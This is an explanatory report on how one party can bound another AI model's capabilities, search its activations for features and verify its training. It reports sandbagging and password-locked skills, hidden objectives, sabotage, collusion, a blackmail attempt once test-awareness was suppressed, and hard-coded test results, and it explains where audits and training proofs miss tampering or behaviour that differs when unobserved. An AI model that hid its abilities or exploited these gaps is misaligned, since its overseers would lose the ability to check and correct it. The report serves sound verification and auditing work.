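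*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models can be trained to hold back a capability. A model with 14 billion parameters passed about 65% of tests on a set of programming tasks, but only about 20% when a task contained a sign of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning barely raised the lower figure in versions trained the most to hold back, but it recovered the skill in versions trained less. In a similar experiment with biology questions, a model's accuracy fell during training that rewarded accuracy.

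Jang and colleagues also looked for this behaviour in the most advanced models of the time, without training them to hold back. Some reasoned explicitly about limiting what they tried when given enough information about their situation. But they were more able to devise a plan than inclined to act on it, and the experiment did not test whether they could keep up the behaviour through real training.

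Supervised fine-tuning is the best available remedy for this problem. A chooses the examples, so the copy can't keep good answers out of its own training data. The programming model that had resisted reinforcement learning recovered its full performance after about 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning on good answers selected from a smaller model's output. Other language models that read the answers could also distinguish the sandbagging model from honest but weaker ones. Small random changes to the fine-tuned weights temporarily raised the model's score on the tasks it was sandbagging and lowered its score on the others.

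Jang and colleagues call these results encouraging but expected. Their models reasoned openly about underperforming and had learned to underperform through narrow fine-tuning that is easy to undo. The experiments did not test gradient hacking, a model's hypothetical ability to control how training changes its own weights. Greenblatt and colleagues also leave out developers who deliberately make a model resist further training, and B's developer might be one of them.

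The case for an elicited ceiling is therefore strongest for skills that A can demonstrate. A can probably produce good examples of many kinds of break-in, and it can easily check whether an attempt succeeded. If a copy of B had the skill but still failed after training on such examples, it would have to be resisting a method that has recovered hidden skills in all of these test models. For attacks that A doesn't know how to carry out, A would have to rely more on reinforcement learning and imperfect examples. Ryd and colleagues' results suggest that this can work, but a low score would be weaker evidence that B lacks the skill.

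### Never learned, or learned and suppressed

Two models can score 5% on a task for different reasons. One may never have learned the skill, while the other learned it and then went through training that suppressed it. The difference matters to A even though B's weights will stay fixed, because the right input, such as a password, might still bring out a suppressed skill.

A relearning test is meant to distinguish a hidden skill from a missing one by measuring how quickly fine-tuning brings it out. The inspector fine-tunes a copy of the subject, B, on relevant material and records its score as training goes on, then does the same with a similar model known never to have learned the skill. If the comparison model needs 5,000 training steps to reach a score of 40% and B's copy needs only 150, B probably already had most of what the skill requires.

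O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, provide the clearest comparison so far. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what remained. They also trained a model on the unfiltered data and then suppressed the same knowledge with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on unwanted topics.

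Filtering a subject out of the training data and suppressing a model's knowledge of it gave similar results in ordinary tests, but not when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further. The filtered models were still substantially resistant to learning the missing subject after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about it. Other researchers have consistently undone suppression within several hundred steps, and sometimes far fewer.

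Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. The articles didn't teach the missing biology, so this was even clearer evidence that the knowledge had survived in the suppressed model. Greenblatt and colleagues saw something similar when they trained password-locked models on the weaker model's poor answers. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, although the examples were no better than the answers the models already gave.

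Fast relearning is good evidence that B had the skill, provided that the comparison model has similar general ability. Otherwise, B might just learn faster. Slow relearning is weaker evidence that B never had the skill, because B's developer might have found a way to make the weights hard to train. The test also has to measure the skill itself. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original biology test, where random guessing would score 25%. They had to remove questions that models could answer without reading them, because fine-tuning might have taught test-taking tricks instead of biology.

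A developer can't assume that every reduction in training data will have this effect. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for its gpt-oss models and roughly halved several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) compared gpt-oss with an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way, and found that the two did about equally well on biology tests.

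A model that never learned certain facts can still use them if someone supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, and a model with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted more kinds of attack than a model with only one. But none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. A claim that B lacks certain facts therefore means little if B can look them up, and the same is true of a storage limit.

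### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues estimated the upper limit of gpt-oss-120b's harmful capabilities before OpenAI released its weights. After the release, anyone would be able to fine-tune the model for harmful uses, so OpenAI tried to do this first. The team assumed an attacker with specialist skills, good training data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. It trained the model to stop refusing requests, and then to perform as well as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

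OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with its own o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" level of capability in both biology and cybersecurity. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles and tested it on harder ones written for professionals. Its score rose slightly, by no more than chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks that required a series of steps, every model scored zero without hints. Other methods, such as supervised fine-tuning and letting the model choose between several possible next moves, added no more than four percentage points. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach the High level even after this training.

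The estimated limit depends on how many attempts the model gets. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the results and estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional set with 367 attempts per puzzle. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't. When A claims a ceiling on B's capability, it should therefore state how many attempts that ceiling allows.

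Wallace and colleagues also give reasons why their ceiling may be too low. The training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and restoring the filtered documents might have helped. Many of the failures in the hacking tests had little to do with hacking skill. The model managed its time badly, had trouble with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. Better software might correct some of these failures without changing the weights.

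### Setting a limit and an expiry date

An elicited ceiling can become outdated even if B's weights never change, because people find better ways to use them. The agreement should therefore give the ceiling an expiry date. Suppose, using invented figures, that A will rely on B's promise only if B would succeed in at most 25% of simulated break-ins, with one attempt at each. On 1 January 2027, specialists fine-tune a copy of B at three levels of spending and test it on 1,000 new simulations at each level.

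| Spent on fine-tuning | Break-ins that succeed |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 4% |
| $100,000 | 7% |
| $1 million | 10% |

1. **Extrapolation.** Each tenfold increase in spending adds 3 percentage points. A thinks that the most anyone would plausibly spend on this is $10 million, which gives 13% if the trend continues.
2. **Safety margin.** A adds 3 points for sampling error, which is about two standard errors of the extrapolated score. It adds another 3 because the same procedure fell up to 3 points short in trials on models with a known hidden skill. The ceiling is now 19%, which is 6 points below the limit.
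3. **Expiry.** A applies each year's new methods to an old model whose weights haven't changed, and finds that they add about 8 points a year. At that rate, B would use up the remaining 6 points in nine months, so the bound lapses on 1 October 2027.

The extrapolation is the weakest step, because three scores can't establish the shape of a curve. Suppose the scores had been 4%, 5% and 10%. The highest score is the same, but the gains grow from 1 point to 5. If the next gain is 9 points, B reaches 19% at $10 million, the safety margin raises the ceiling to 25%, and the bound expires on the day of the test. The margin also assumes that B is no better at hiding its abilities than the models in A's trials.

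Progress in elicitation may come in jumps instead of a steady 8 points a year, so the parties could agree that the bound lapses early if a new method raises the old model's score by more than 6 points. A would then have to repeat the test with the new method, so the parties also need to agree on who keeps the copy of B between tests and who pays for the next test.

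## Whether a particular learned feature is present

An elicited ceiling describes how well B could do on a task. A might also want to know whether B represents something specific, such as the layout of A's computer network or the date when the promise lapses. Inspectors look for such features in activations, so A needs to run B on inputs that A chooses.

### Directions and dictionaries

The activations of one layer at one token form a list of n numbers, which is a point in n-dimensional space. Interpretability researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space and is more active the further the point lies in that direction. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent many more than n concepts this way, because only a few are active at once and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost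 at right angles to each other. Single units therefore often respond to several unrelated things, so A can't work out what B represents by examining its units one at a time.

If A already has a concept in mind, it can record B's activations on pairs of prompts that differ only in that concept, and take the average difference as a candidate direction. A sparse autoencoder finds candidates without a list of concepts to look for. It is a small extra network that learns its own list of directions, called a dictionary, and describes each set of activations x as a weighted sum of a few of them:

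z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of z is its weight. The function f, often ReLU, sets most of the weights to zero. Training adjusts both tables to reduce the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the autoencoder's version. The second term is λ times the sum of the weights, which penalizes descriptions that use many directions.

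Suppose a toy dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are (3, 4). The autoencoder could describe them exactly as 3 of the first direction plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third. The coefficients add up to 7 in the first description and 5 in the second, and training favours the smaller total. The second description is correct if the network represents one concept there, but not if two separate concepts happened to be active together.

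Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained some with 73,728 directions for a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, or 32 for each number in the layer's activation vector.

### From a candidate to evidence

A direction in the dictionary is only a candidate for the feature, even if the autoencoder does well on the usual tests. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with some parts held at or near random values. These scored 0.87 on the interpretability of their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 on making targeted changes to a model's answers, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. Good overall scores therefore don't show that a dictionary matches the concepts the network uses, so A has to test each feature it cares about.

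Suppose A suspects that a direction v in B's activations stands for A's own network. A could test this in four steps:

1. **Inputs.** A runs B on new prompts. The direction should be active when a prompt concerns A's network, in any wording or language, and inactive when it concerns another company's network.
2. **Removal.** A subtracts the part of the activations that lies along v, so that h becomes h − (h·v)v if v has length 1. B should get worse at questions about A's network and stay about as good at everything else.
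3. **Addition.** A adds a multiple of v to the activations on an unrelated prompt. B should start to bring up A's network.
4. **Control.** A repeats the removal and addition with random directions of the same size, which should not have these effects.

A should write down the expected effects before running the test, since almost any change in behaviour can look meaningful afterwards. The weights can help A predict these effects. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares a feature's direction with the tables that a language model uses to read and write tokens. The comparison suggests which tokens activate the feature and which it makes more likely. Experiments on the running model then check those predictions.

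A direction can pass the first step and fail the others, because a network may encode information that it doesn't use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues split the direction for a concept into a part linked to words the model might say, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. When the model had thought of one item, swapping the first part for that of another item put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in only 5%. An inspector who had found only the remainder would have found a real trace of the concept, but one with very little influence on what the model reported.

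The autoencoder can also fail to register a feature that is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained autoencoders on a toy network with 22 known features and looked for a dictionary entry whose direction closely matched each one. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matching entries never became active when their feature was present, compared with 2 of the 22 in a well-trained one.

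Some of these failures come from the way networks pack features together. Two features can point in opposite directions along the same line. The usual similarity measure ignores the sign, so one dictionary entry matches both. But the entry can have only positive weights, so it activates for one feature and stays at zero for the other. An inspector monitoring that entry would never see the second feature, although pushing the activations backwards along the line would still change the network's output. Bal's evidence comes mostly from toy networks. In a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an early language model, he found matches for only 7 of 83 concepts, and 1 of the 7 was inactive in this way.

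### Concepts that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues' paper, published in July 2026, introduced a way to read some features without training an autoencoder. Their Jacobian lens starts from the activations h at one layer and asks how a small change there would affect the final layer, both at that token and at later ones. For a single prompt, a table of derivatives (a Jacobian) gives the answer. Averaging these tables over 1,000 prompts gives one table J for each layer, and the readout is

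softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

where W_U is the model's own table for turning final activations into a score for each token, norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activations dispose the model to say at some point, averaged over many contexts. The words need not appear in its next output. When Sonnet 4.5 copied an unrelated sentence after an instruction to work out 3² − 2 in its head, the readout moved from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven".

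Interventions confirmed that the model uses these representations. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and found "Soccer" in the readout. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, the model named rugby. Suppressing the most active of these directions throughout the middle layers reduced accuracy to near zero on questions that need several unspoken steps, but hardly affected simple tasks such as classifying a text's sentiment.

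The most relevant experiment for A concerns whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional job with access to company email, where it could learn that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. The readout contained "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". In 180 runs, the model never attempted blackmail. When the experimenters suppressed about 30 directions for words like "fake" and "scenario", the model called the situation a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognizing the test had therefore prevented some bad behaviour, although the model still refused in the other 167 runs, usually on ethical grounds.

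Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that every sophisticated plan must show up in the readout. A behaviour that training has made automatic might bypass these representations. The lens reads single tokens, so a concept with no one-word name may appear in pieces or not at all. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the model relates them. Some readouts make no sense to a human reader. The lens finds almost nothing in roughly the first third of the layers, and it is unclear whether it is missing something or there is nothing to find.

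### Audits of models with planted secrets

These methods are easiest to judge on models whose hidden properties are already known. For one such test in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to believe that reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during training) have certain biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to cater to these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to discover the hidden objective, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

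Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to the same model. "Reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words at the start of its answers, even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. But the experimenters already knew the objective and chose to look for those two words. An inspector who didn't know it would have seen them in a list with "assistant", "chat" and "bot", and might not have guessed what they meant.

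*AuditBench* tests blind searches on a larger scale. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or flattering the user. The models learned their behaviour from either documents describing it or example conversations, then had one of two kinds of further training to stop them confessing. An AI investigator used various tools to question each model and made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

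With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It had a second language model write many varied openings for the subject model to continue as plain text. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in particular cases. For one set of models that opposed AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without an autoencoder and in 8 of 16 with one, because features related to regulation helped it choose what to ask about. Two of the tools that don't use internals reached 15 of 16 on the same models.

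Finding the relevant feature was sometimes not enough to identify a behaviour. For example, some models faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator, so a more capable one might make better use of the same features.

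Averaging can also hide good evidence. In a test at Anthropic, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) asked a human auditor to classify five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. With the help of an automated agent, the auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had collected clear examples from the other two, but they were lost in averages over roughly 2,100 transcripts. A should therefore look at the most suspicious readings individually instead of averaging them. However, the saboteurs were not trained to conceal themselves, so B might be harder to assess.

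### What a search can miss

If A searches B for a feature and finds nothing, the feature may still be in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, where it would have no dictionary entry for A to find. The fully trained autoencoders in Korznikov and colleagues' main comparison explained about 85% of the variance in a language model's activations, leaving about 15% in the error x − x̂.

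A small reconstruction error doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the true features, because many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations. Korznikov and colleagues tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. Each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports that none of 200 autoencoders recovered all 256 features in its artificial data.

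Almost all the features that Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders found were among the most common. Training reduces the average error, and a rare feature contributes very little to that average. In their data, the most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 316,000, so the rarest features count about 20,000 times less in training than equally strong features that are among the most common. The features that would worry A are probably rare in B's ordinary work, so A should train the autoencoder on many inputs that would activate them.

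A dictionary can also divide a concept in ways that hide it. In feature splitting, several narrow entries replace a general one. B's dictionary might have separate entries for the mail server, backups and login page of A's network, but none for the network as a whole. If A removed only one of these entries, most of B's knowledge would remain, and A might wrongly conclude that the concept has no effect. In feature absorption, a general entry exists but stays inactive on some inputs because a more specific entry activates instead. Bal cites work by Chanin and colleagues, who found absorption in autoencoders for real language models and could not remove it by changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity.

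The Jacobian lens does not rely on a dictionary, but it can also miss features. The directions it reads account for at most 10% of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations. In one experiment, the model correctly supplied an adjective where a passage required one as the next word, but "adjective" appeared in the readout only when the experimenters asked about the part of speech. The model was using the property in both cases, so a property's absence from the readout may mean only that nothing in the prompt required the model to name it.

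### Counting the misses

A can estimate how often its search fails by testing it on features known to be present. Another team trains a feature into a copy of B, confirms its presence with removal and addition tests, and gives the copy to searchers who don't know what it contains. The searchers also receive copies without a planted feature, to measure the false-alarm rate. The planted features should concern invented subjects, such as the network of a fictional company. If the team planted knowledge of A's real network, an unaltered copy would not be a reliable control, because B might already have that knowledge.

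If the search misses each planted feature with probability m, and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in 100 trials is (1 − m)^100. This falls to 5% when m is about 0.03. If A finds all 100 planted features, it can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3%. The table gives the corresponding upper limits for other results.

| Trials | Misses | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
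|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 61% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

The first row matches a result in Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, where an automated agent found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models. The agent missed 30%, but with only ten trials, the true miss rate could be twice as high. The agent looked for behaviours by questioning the models, so the figure doesn't apply to a search for features.

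These limits apply only to features like the ones in the trials. In *AuditBench*, the best tool missed about 13% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and then had the milder training against confessing. Searches missed an average of about 78% of the time on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation there by more than about two percentage points. Someone who had tested only the first group would have greatly underestimated the miss rate for the second.

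Planted features may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, whereas a feature that B acquired over its whole training could be more spread out. Testing 100 copies made with the same recipe is also close to repeating a single trial 100 times, so the planting team should vary the subject, the training method and the strength of the feature.

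The detection rate is even harder to estimate if B's developer has prepared for the inspection. Suppose the search always misses a certain kind of feature, which makes up 3% of those the planting team might choose. A run of 100 trials has about a 5% chance of including none of that kind, so A could get a perfect result despite the gap. B's developer would try to use exactly that kind. A should therefore have some of the features planted by people whose task is to defeat the search, and set the detection rate at d = 1 − m, where m is the fraction of those features the search misses. Even if the search found all of them, it could still miss others, because some networks can hide behaviour that no efficient inspector could detect.

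### Two features that A might look for in B

A would care whether B knows about A's systems because that knowledge would make an attack easier. A could give B partial descriptions of A's network, see whether B fills in details that A never published, and look for the direction that carries them. If removing that direction stopped B from supplying the details, A would have good evidence that B has the knowledge and can use it.

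Knowledge of A's network would not show that B plans to attack. B may have learned about it from shared work or from technical documents in its training data. An honest B might need some of this knowledge, because it can't stay out of A's machines unless it can recognize them. The same is true of a concept of when the promise lapses. B needs to know the end date to keep the promise until then, and may be entitled to behave differently afterwards.

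*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) used the Jacobian lens to measure how often suspicious concepts appear in agents with honest instructions. The agents were copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, working together in groups. Just before the agents replied, the lens showed a concept related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in 86 of 100 agents instructed to collude, and in 33 of the same 100 when they had honest instructions. At these rates, if one agent in ten were colluding, only about 22% of the agents with such a concept would be colluders.

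A narrower concept can be better evidence. Remorse appeared in 51 of the colluding agents and 3 of the honest ones, so with the same starting odds, about 65% of the agents showing it would be colluders. But almost half of the colluders didn't show remorse, and these agents hadn't been trained to hide it.

To learn more about B's intentions, A would have to connect the feature to B's conduct. It could put a copy of B in a simulated network with an opportunity to break the promise, then suppress the features that mark the situation as a test, as Gurnee and colleagues did in the blackmail experiment. If the copy attacked only when those features were suppressed, A would have strong grounds for suspicion. A would also need to suppress unrelated features as a control, because damaging the copy's neural network might itself cause strange behaviour. If the copy never attacked, A would have learned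 only about those simulations and the features it had found.

Evidence that a feature is absent would be useful to A mainly when the feature represents knowledge B couldn't easily get elsewhere. For example, A might report that searchers found no knowledge of its unpublished network layout in B, and that the same search found all 100 comparable features planted in copies of B. Showing that B has no concept of the end date would be much less useful, since B could check the date in the agreement against a clock whenever it needed to.

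## Whether the weights fit a declared training objective

A search for features concerns what B represents now. B's developer might instead offer A an account of how B came to be that way, for example that training rewarded B for finishing its tasks and penalized any contact with machines outside them. The developer could be making any of three claims:

- The declared training run produced these weights.
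- These weights are close to the best ones for the declared objective.
- Training had no other objective.

A run that stops early can produce weights far from the best for the declared objective, and weights close to the best may come from a run other than the declared one. Even a fully documented run can serve a second purpose if a few of its examples teach B something the developer didn't mention. A therefore needs separate evidence that the weights are close to the best for the objective, that they came from the declared run, and that the run had no undeclared purpose.

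### Re-running parts of the training

Repeating the training and comparing the weights fails as a check even if the developer is honest. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck* that two runs of the same procedure from different random starting weights end with different and equally valid weights. Even with the same starting weights, rounding differences between chips build up over a long run. These differences stay small over a few steps, so a verifier can check a run in short segments.

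*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the basic method. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the settings and the order of the data. The verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the next k training steps and compares the result with the next saved set. The two must differ by less than a tolerance δ, which must be larger than the hardware noise but much smaller than the distance between two separate runs. To save work, the verifier repeats only some of the steps, such as those with the largest updates.

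Jia and colleagues wanted to stop someone who had stolen a finished model from faking a training record with less work than honest training takes. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) later produced forgeries that took little computation and passed the check. They traced the lack of a security proof to open problems in learning theory. A has a harder problem, because B's developer has already done the training and can put even more computation into a forgery.

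Some false accounts of training can't be detected from the weights. Suppose a model has a single weight w, trained to match a target. The mean squared error has slope 2w − 6 for a batch with targets 2 and 4, and also for a batch with two targets of 3. Both batches change w in the same way, so even a complete set of saved weights can't show which one the developer used. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves more generally that training on either of two datasets can lead to exactly the same set of models.

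*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a protocol that makes this kind of substitution harder. The developer must derive its random seed from a hash of the dataset, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data changes at all. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Altering one example therefore changes the order, so the developer can't tailor examples to a particular moment in training.

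Their other main test relies on a model briefly doing better on examples it has just trained on than on similar ones it has never seen. Each saved set of weights should therefore show this advantage most strongly for the data listed just before it. The verifier only has to run the model, and testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training, not counting any segments the verifier re-runs. Choi and colleagues tried several deceptions on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The last row gives a limit that they acknowledge but did not test.

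| What the developer does | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Joins the end of one run to the start of another | A jump in the weights, and no sign of the earlier data in the later model |
| Hides the jump with invented checkpoints | The invented checkpoints show no advantage on the data listed for them |
| Leaves out some of the declared data | Too small an advantage on that segment's data |
| Adds a lot of undeclared data to one segment | An unusually large change in the weights, which re-running confirms |
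| Adds a modest amount of undeclared data to a few segments | Nothing reliable |
| Makes small direct edits to the weights | Nothing reliable |

A modest amount of data or a small edit could be enough to plant a backdoor, so the last two rows are the most serious for A. The scheme also excludes reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data and nobody can hash it in advance. The developer's claim about B's reward concerns this kind of training.

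Random checks are also weak against small additions. If a developer fabricates a share s of the segments and the verifier re-runs k segments at random, Nguyen and colleagues show that the chance of catching a fabricated one is at least 1 − (1 − s)^k. With a tenth of the segments fabricated, 29 checks catch the developer about 95% of the time. With only one in 1,000 fabricated, that falls to about 3%. The developer must also commit to its record before it learns which segments the verifier will check.

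Nguyen and colleagues combined these checks with a statistical comparison between the submitted run and the verifier's own run. The comparison detected strong, persistent tampering, but not fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics. Verification required 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources of training the model again, mostly because of the verifier's run. The networks had only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters.

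Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record every training step instead of occasional checkpoints. Their system takes a fingerprint of the weights before and after each update. The fingerprint after one update must match the fingerprint before the next, which makes it hard to insert an undeclared update. The system also replays random steps to check that they followed the declared procedure. A verifier who has the training data can also check whether it included a particular document. With this system, training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long.

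That speed depends on a small program that runs on the developer's own machines and signs the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate this program. That may be reasonable for a public leaderboard, but B's developer might have much more to gain from cheating. A may also have different hardware from B's developer. *OVIG* (2026) handles this by comparing gradients and allowing for legitimate differences between machines.

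### Proving every step

A cryptographic proof could cover the whole run without sampling. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer commits to the data and the weights, then proves that the declared algorithm produced the weights from the data, without revealing anything else about either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that this is much harder than proving that a finished model produced a single answer, because training is long and often random, and each step depends on the last. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), a system called Kaizen keeps the final proof short by making each step's proof also cover the proof before it.

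*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image network. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about 188 days, and probably longer because GPT-2 is larger than the version of VGG-11 that Kaizen used. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for a network with 10 million parameters, but each step covered only 64 examples, compared with almost half a million tokens per step in the GPT-2 run.

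If both parties trust an auditor with the data, re-running the training still takes much less computation than proving it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) claims a 220-fold gain in efficiency over Kaizen on a similar task. Developers can also limit what they prove, as in *VeriLoRA* (2025), which covers only fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional tables.

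If the dataset stays secret, even a perfect proof would show A only that B came from some fixed dataset. A still wouldn't know whether that dataset contains 200 examples of breaking into other companies' machines.

### Limits on how far fine-tuning moved the weights

If B is a fine-tuned version of a model that A already knows, A could ask how much fine-tuning changed it. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, describe zero-knowledge certificates for the difference Δ between a reference model's weights and the new ones. For each table of weights, a certificate can limit one of three quantities:

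- **Norm:** the square root of the sum of the squared changes is at most ε.
- **Rank:** Δ is a sum of at most r simple tables, each the product of one column and one row. LoRA produces changes of this kind.
- **Sparsity:** at most k weights changed.

The sparsity check shows how a short proof can cover millions of weights. The developer commits to a list of at most k changes. The verifier then picks a random multiplier for every weight in the model, and the developer proves that the weighted sum of all actual changes equals the weighted sum of the listed ones. If the developer left a change off the list, the two sums would almost certainly differ.

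In trials, the rank check rejected all 500 rank-16 updates that were declared to have rank 8. For 48 tables in GPT-2, the proofs took 1.4 minutes to produce and about a millisecond to check. The norm certificate is less convincing. It computes 40 sums, randomly adding or subtracting each change, and accepts the update if every sum is below a threshold. Shang and colleagues report that it rejected 498 of 500 updates whose norm was 1.5ε. But the settings they give put the threshold at about 4.4ε, and a single sum for such an update would exceed that only about 0.3% of the time. By that calculation, 40 sums would reject about 13% of these updates, not 99.6%, so A shouldn't rely on the norm certificate until someone explains the discrepancy.

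If A has both sets of weights, it doesn't need a certificate. It can subtract one from the other and measure the difference exactly, and no preparation by B's developer can affect the result. Interpreting the difference is harder. A rank-8 change to a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights still lets the developer choose about 65,000 numbers, which could be plenty for a hidden trigger. Shang and colleagues say that their method constrains how the weights change but not how the model behaves.

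A limit on drift might still save A some work when an agreement comes up for renewal. Suppose A inspected last year's B thoroughly and this year's version differs from it by a rank-8 update. A could carry over a finding from last year if it could show that no rank-8 update would overturn that finding. Otherwise, the certificate only helps A decide where to look again.

### The gradient test

A can test whether B's weights are close to the best for a declared loss by calculating the gradient of that loss at those weights, using data like B's training data. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. At the best weights it is zero, because otherwise a small step would reduce the loss. Developers often stop training large models before that point, so an honest B may have a gradient far from zero, and A and B would have to agree on how large a gradient to accept.

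A more serious problem is that very different networks can pass. Suppose a toy model has two inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if a machine is off limits, and the second, x₂, is 1 if someone is monitoring the model. The output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ measures how strongly the model keeps away from the machine. In every training example, the machine is off limits and someone is watching, so the input is (1, 1), and the target is 2. The loss is

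L = (w₁ + w₂ − 2)²

and its gradient is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 2) for each weight. Any weights that add up to 2 make both the loss and the gradient zero, including (2, 0) and (0, 2). When the machine is off limits but nobody is watching, the input is (1, 0). The first model then gives 2 and keeps away as before, while the second gives 0.

A developer could exploit this freedom to train in a second objective. If it secretly wanted an output of −5 when nobody is watching, it could use the weights (−5, 7), which also meet the declared objective perfectly. The gradient test can detect a second objective that raises the declared loss, because further training could then lower that loss, but not one that applies only in situations the declared data never covers.

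Knowing the training history would help. The gradient is the same for both weights, so ordinary training changes them by equal amounts. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), while a run that starts at (1, −1) ends at (2, 0). A developer who can choose the starting weights can therefore choose how the model behaves when it is not being observed. Choi and colleagues' rule about the random seed removes most of that choice.

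Liang and colleagues offer a related test that measures the loss itself. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor picks the test examples, so the developer can't train the model on them. The developer then proves in zero knowledge what loss the model gets on those examples. Liang and colleagues estimate that the main operations take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, however long the training took. A low loss on fresh examples is good evidence that B does well at the declared task, but it doesn't show that training on that task produced B. In the toy case, every fresh example like the training data would again have the input (1, 1).

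### The reward that a model's behaviour implies

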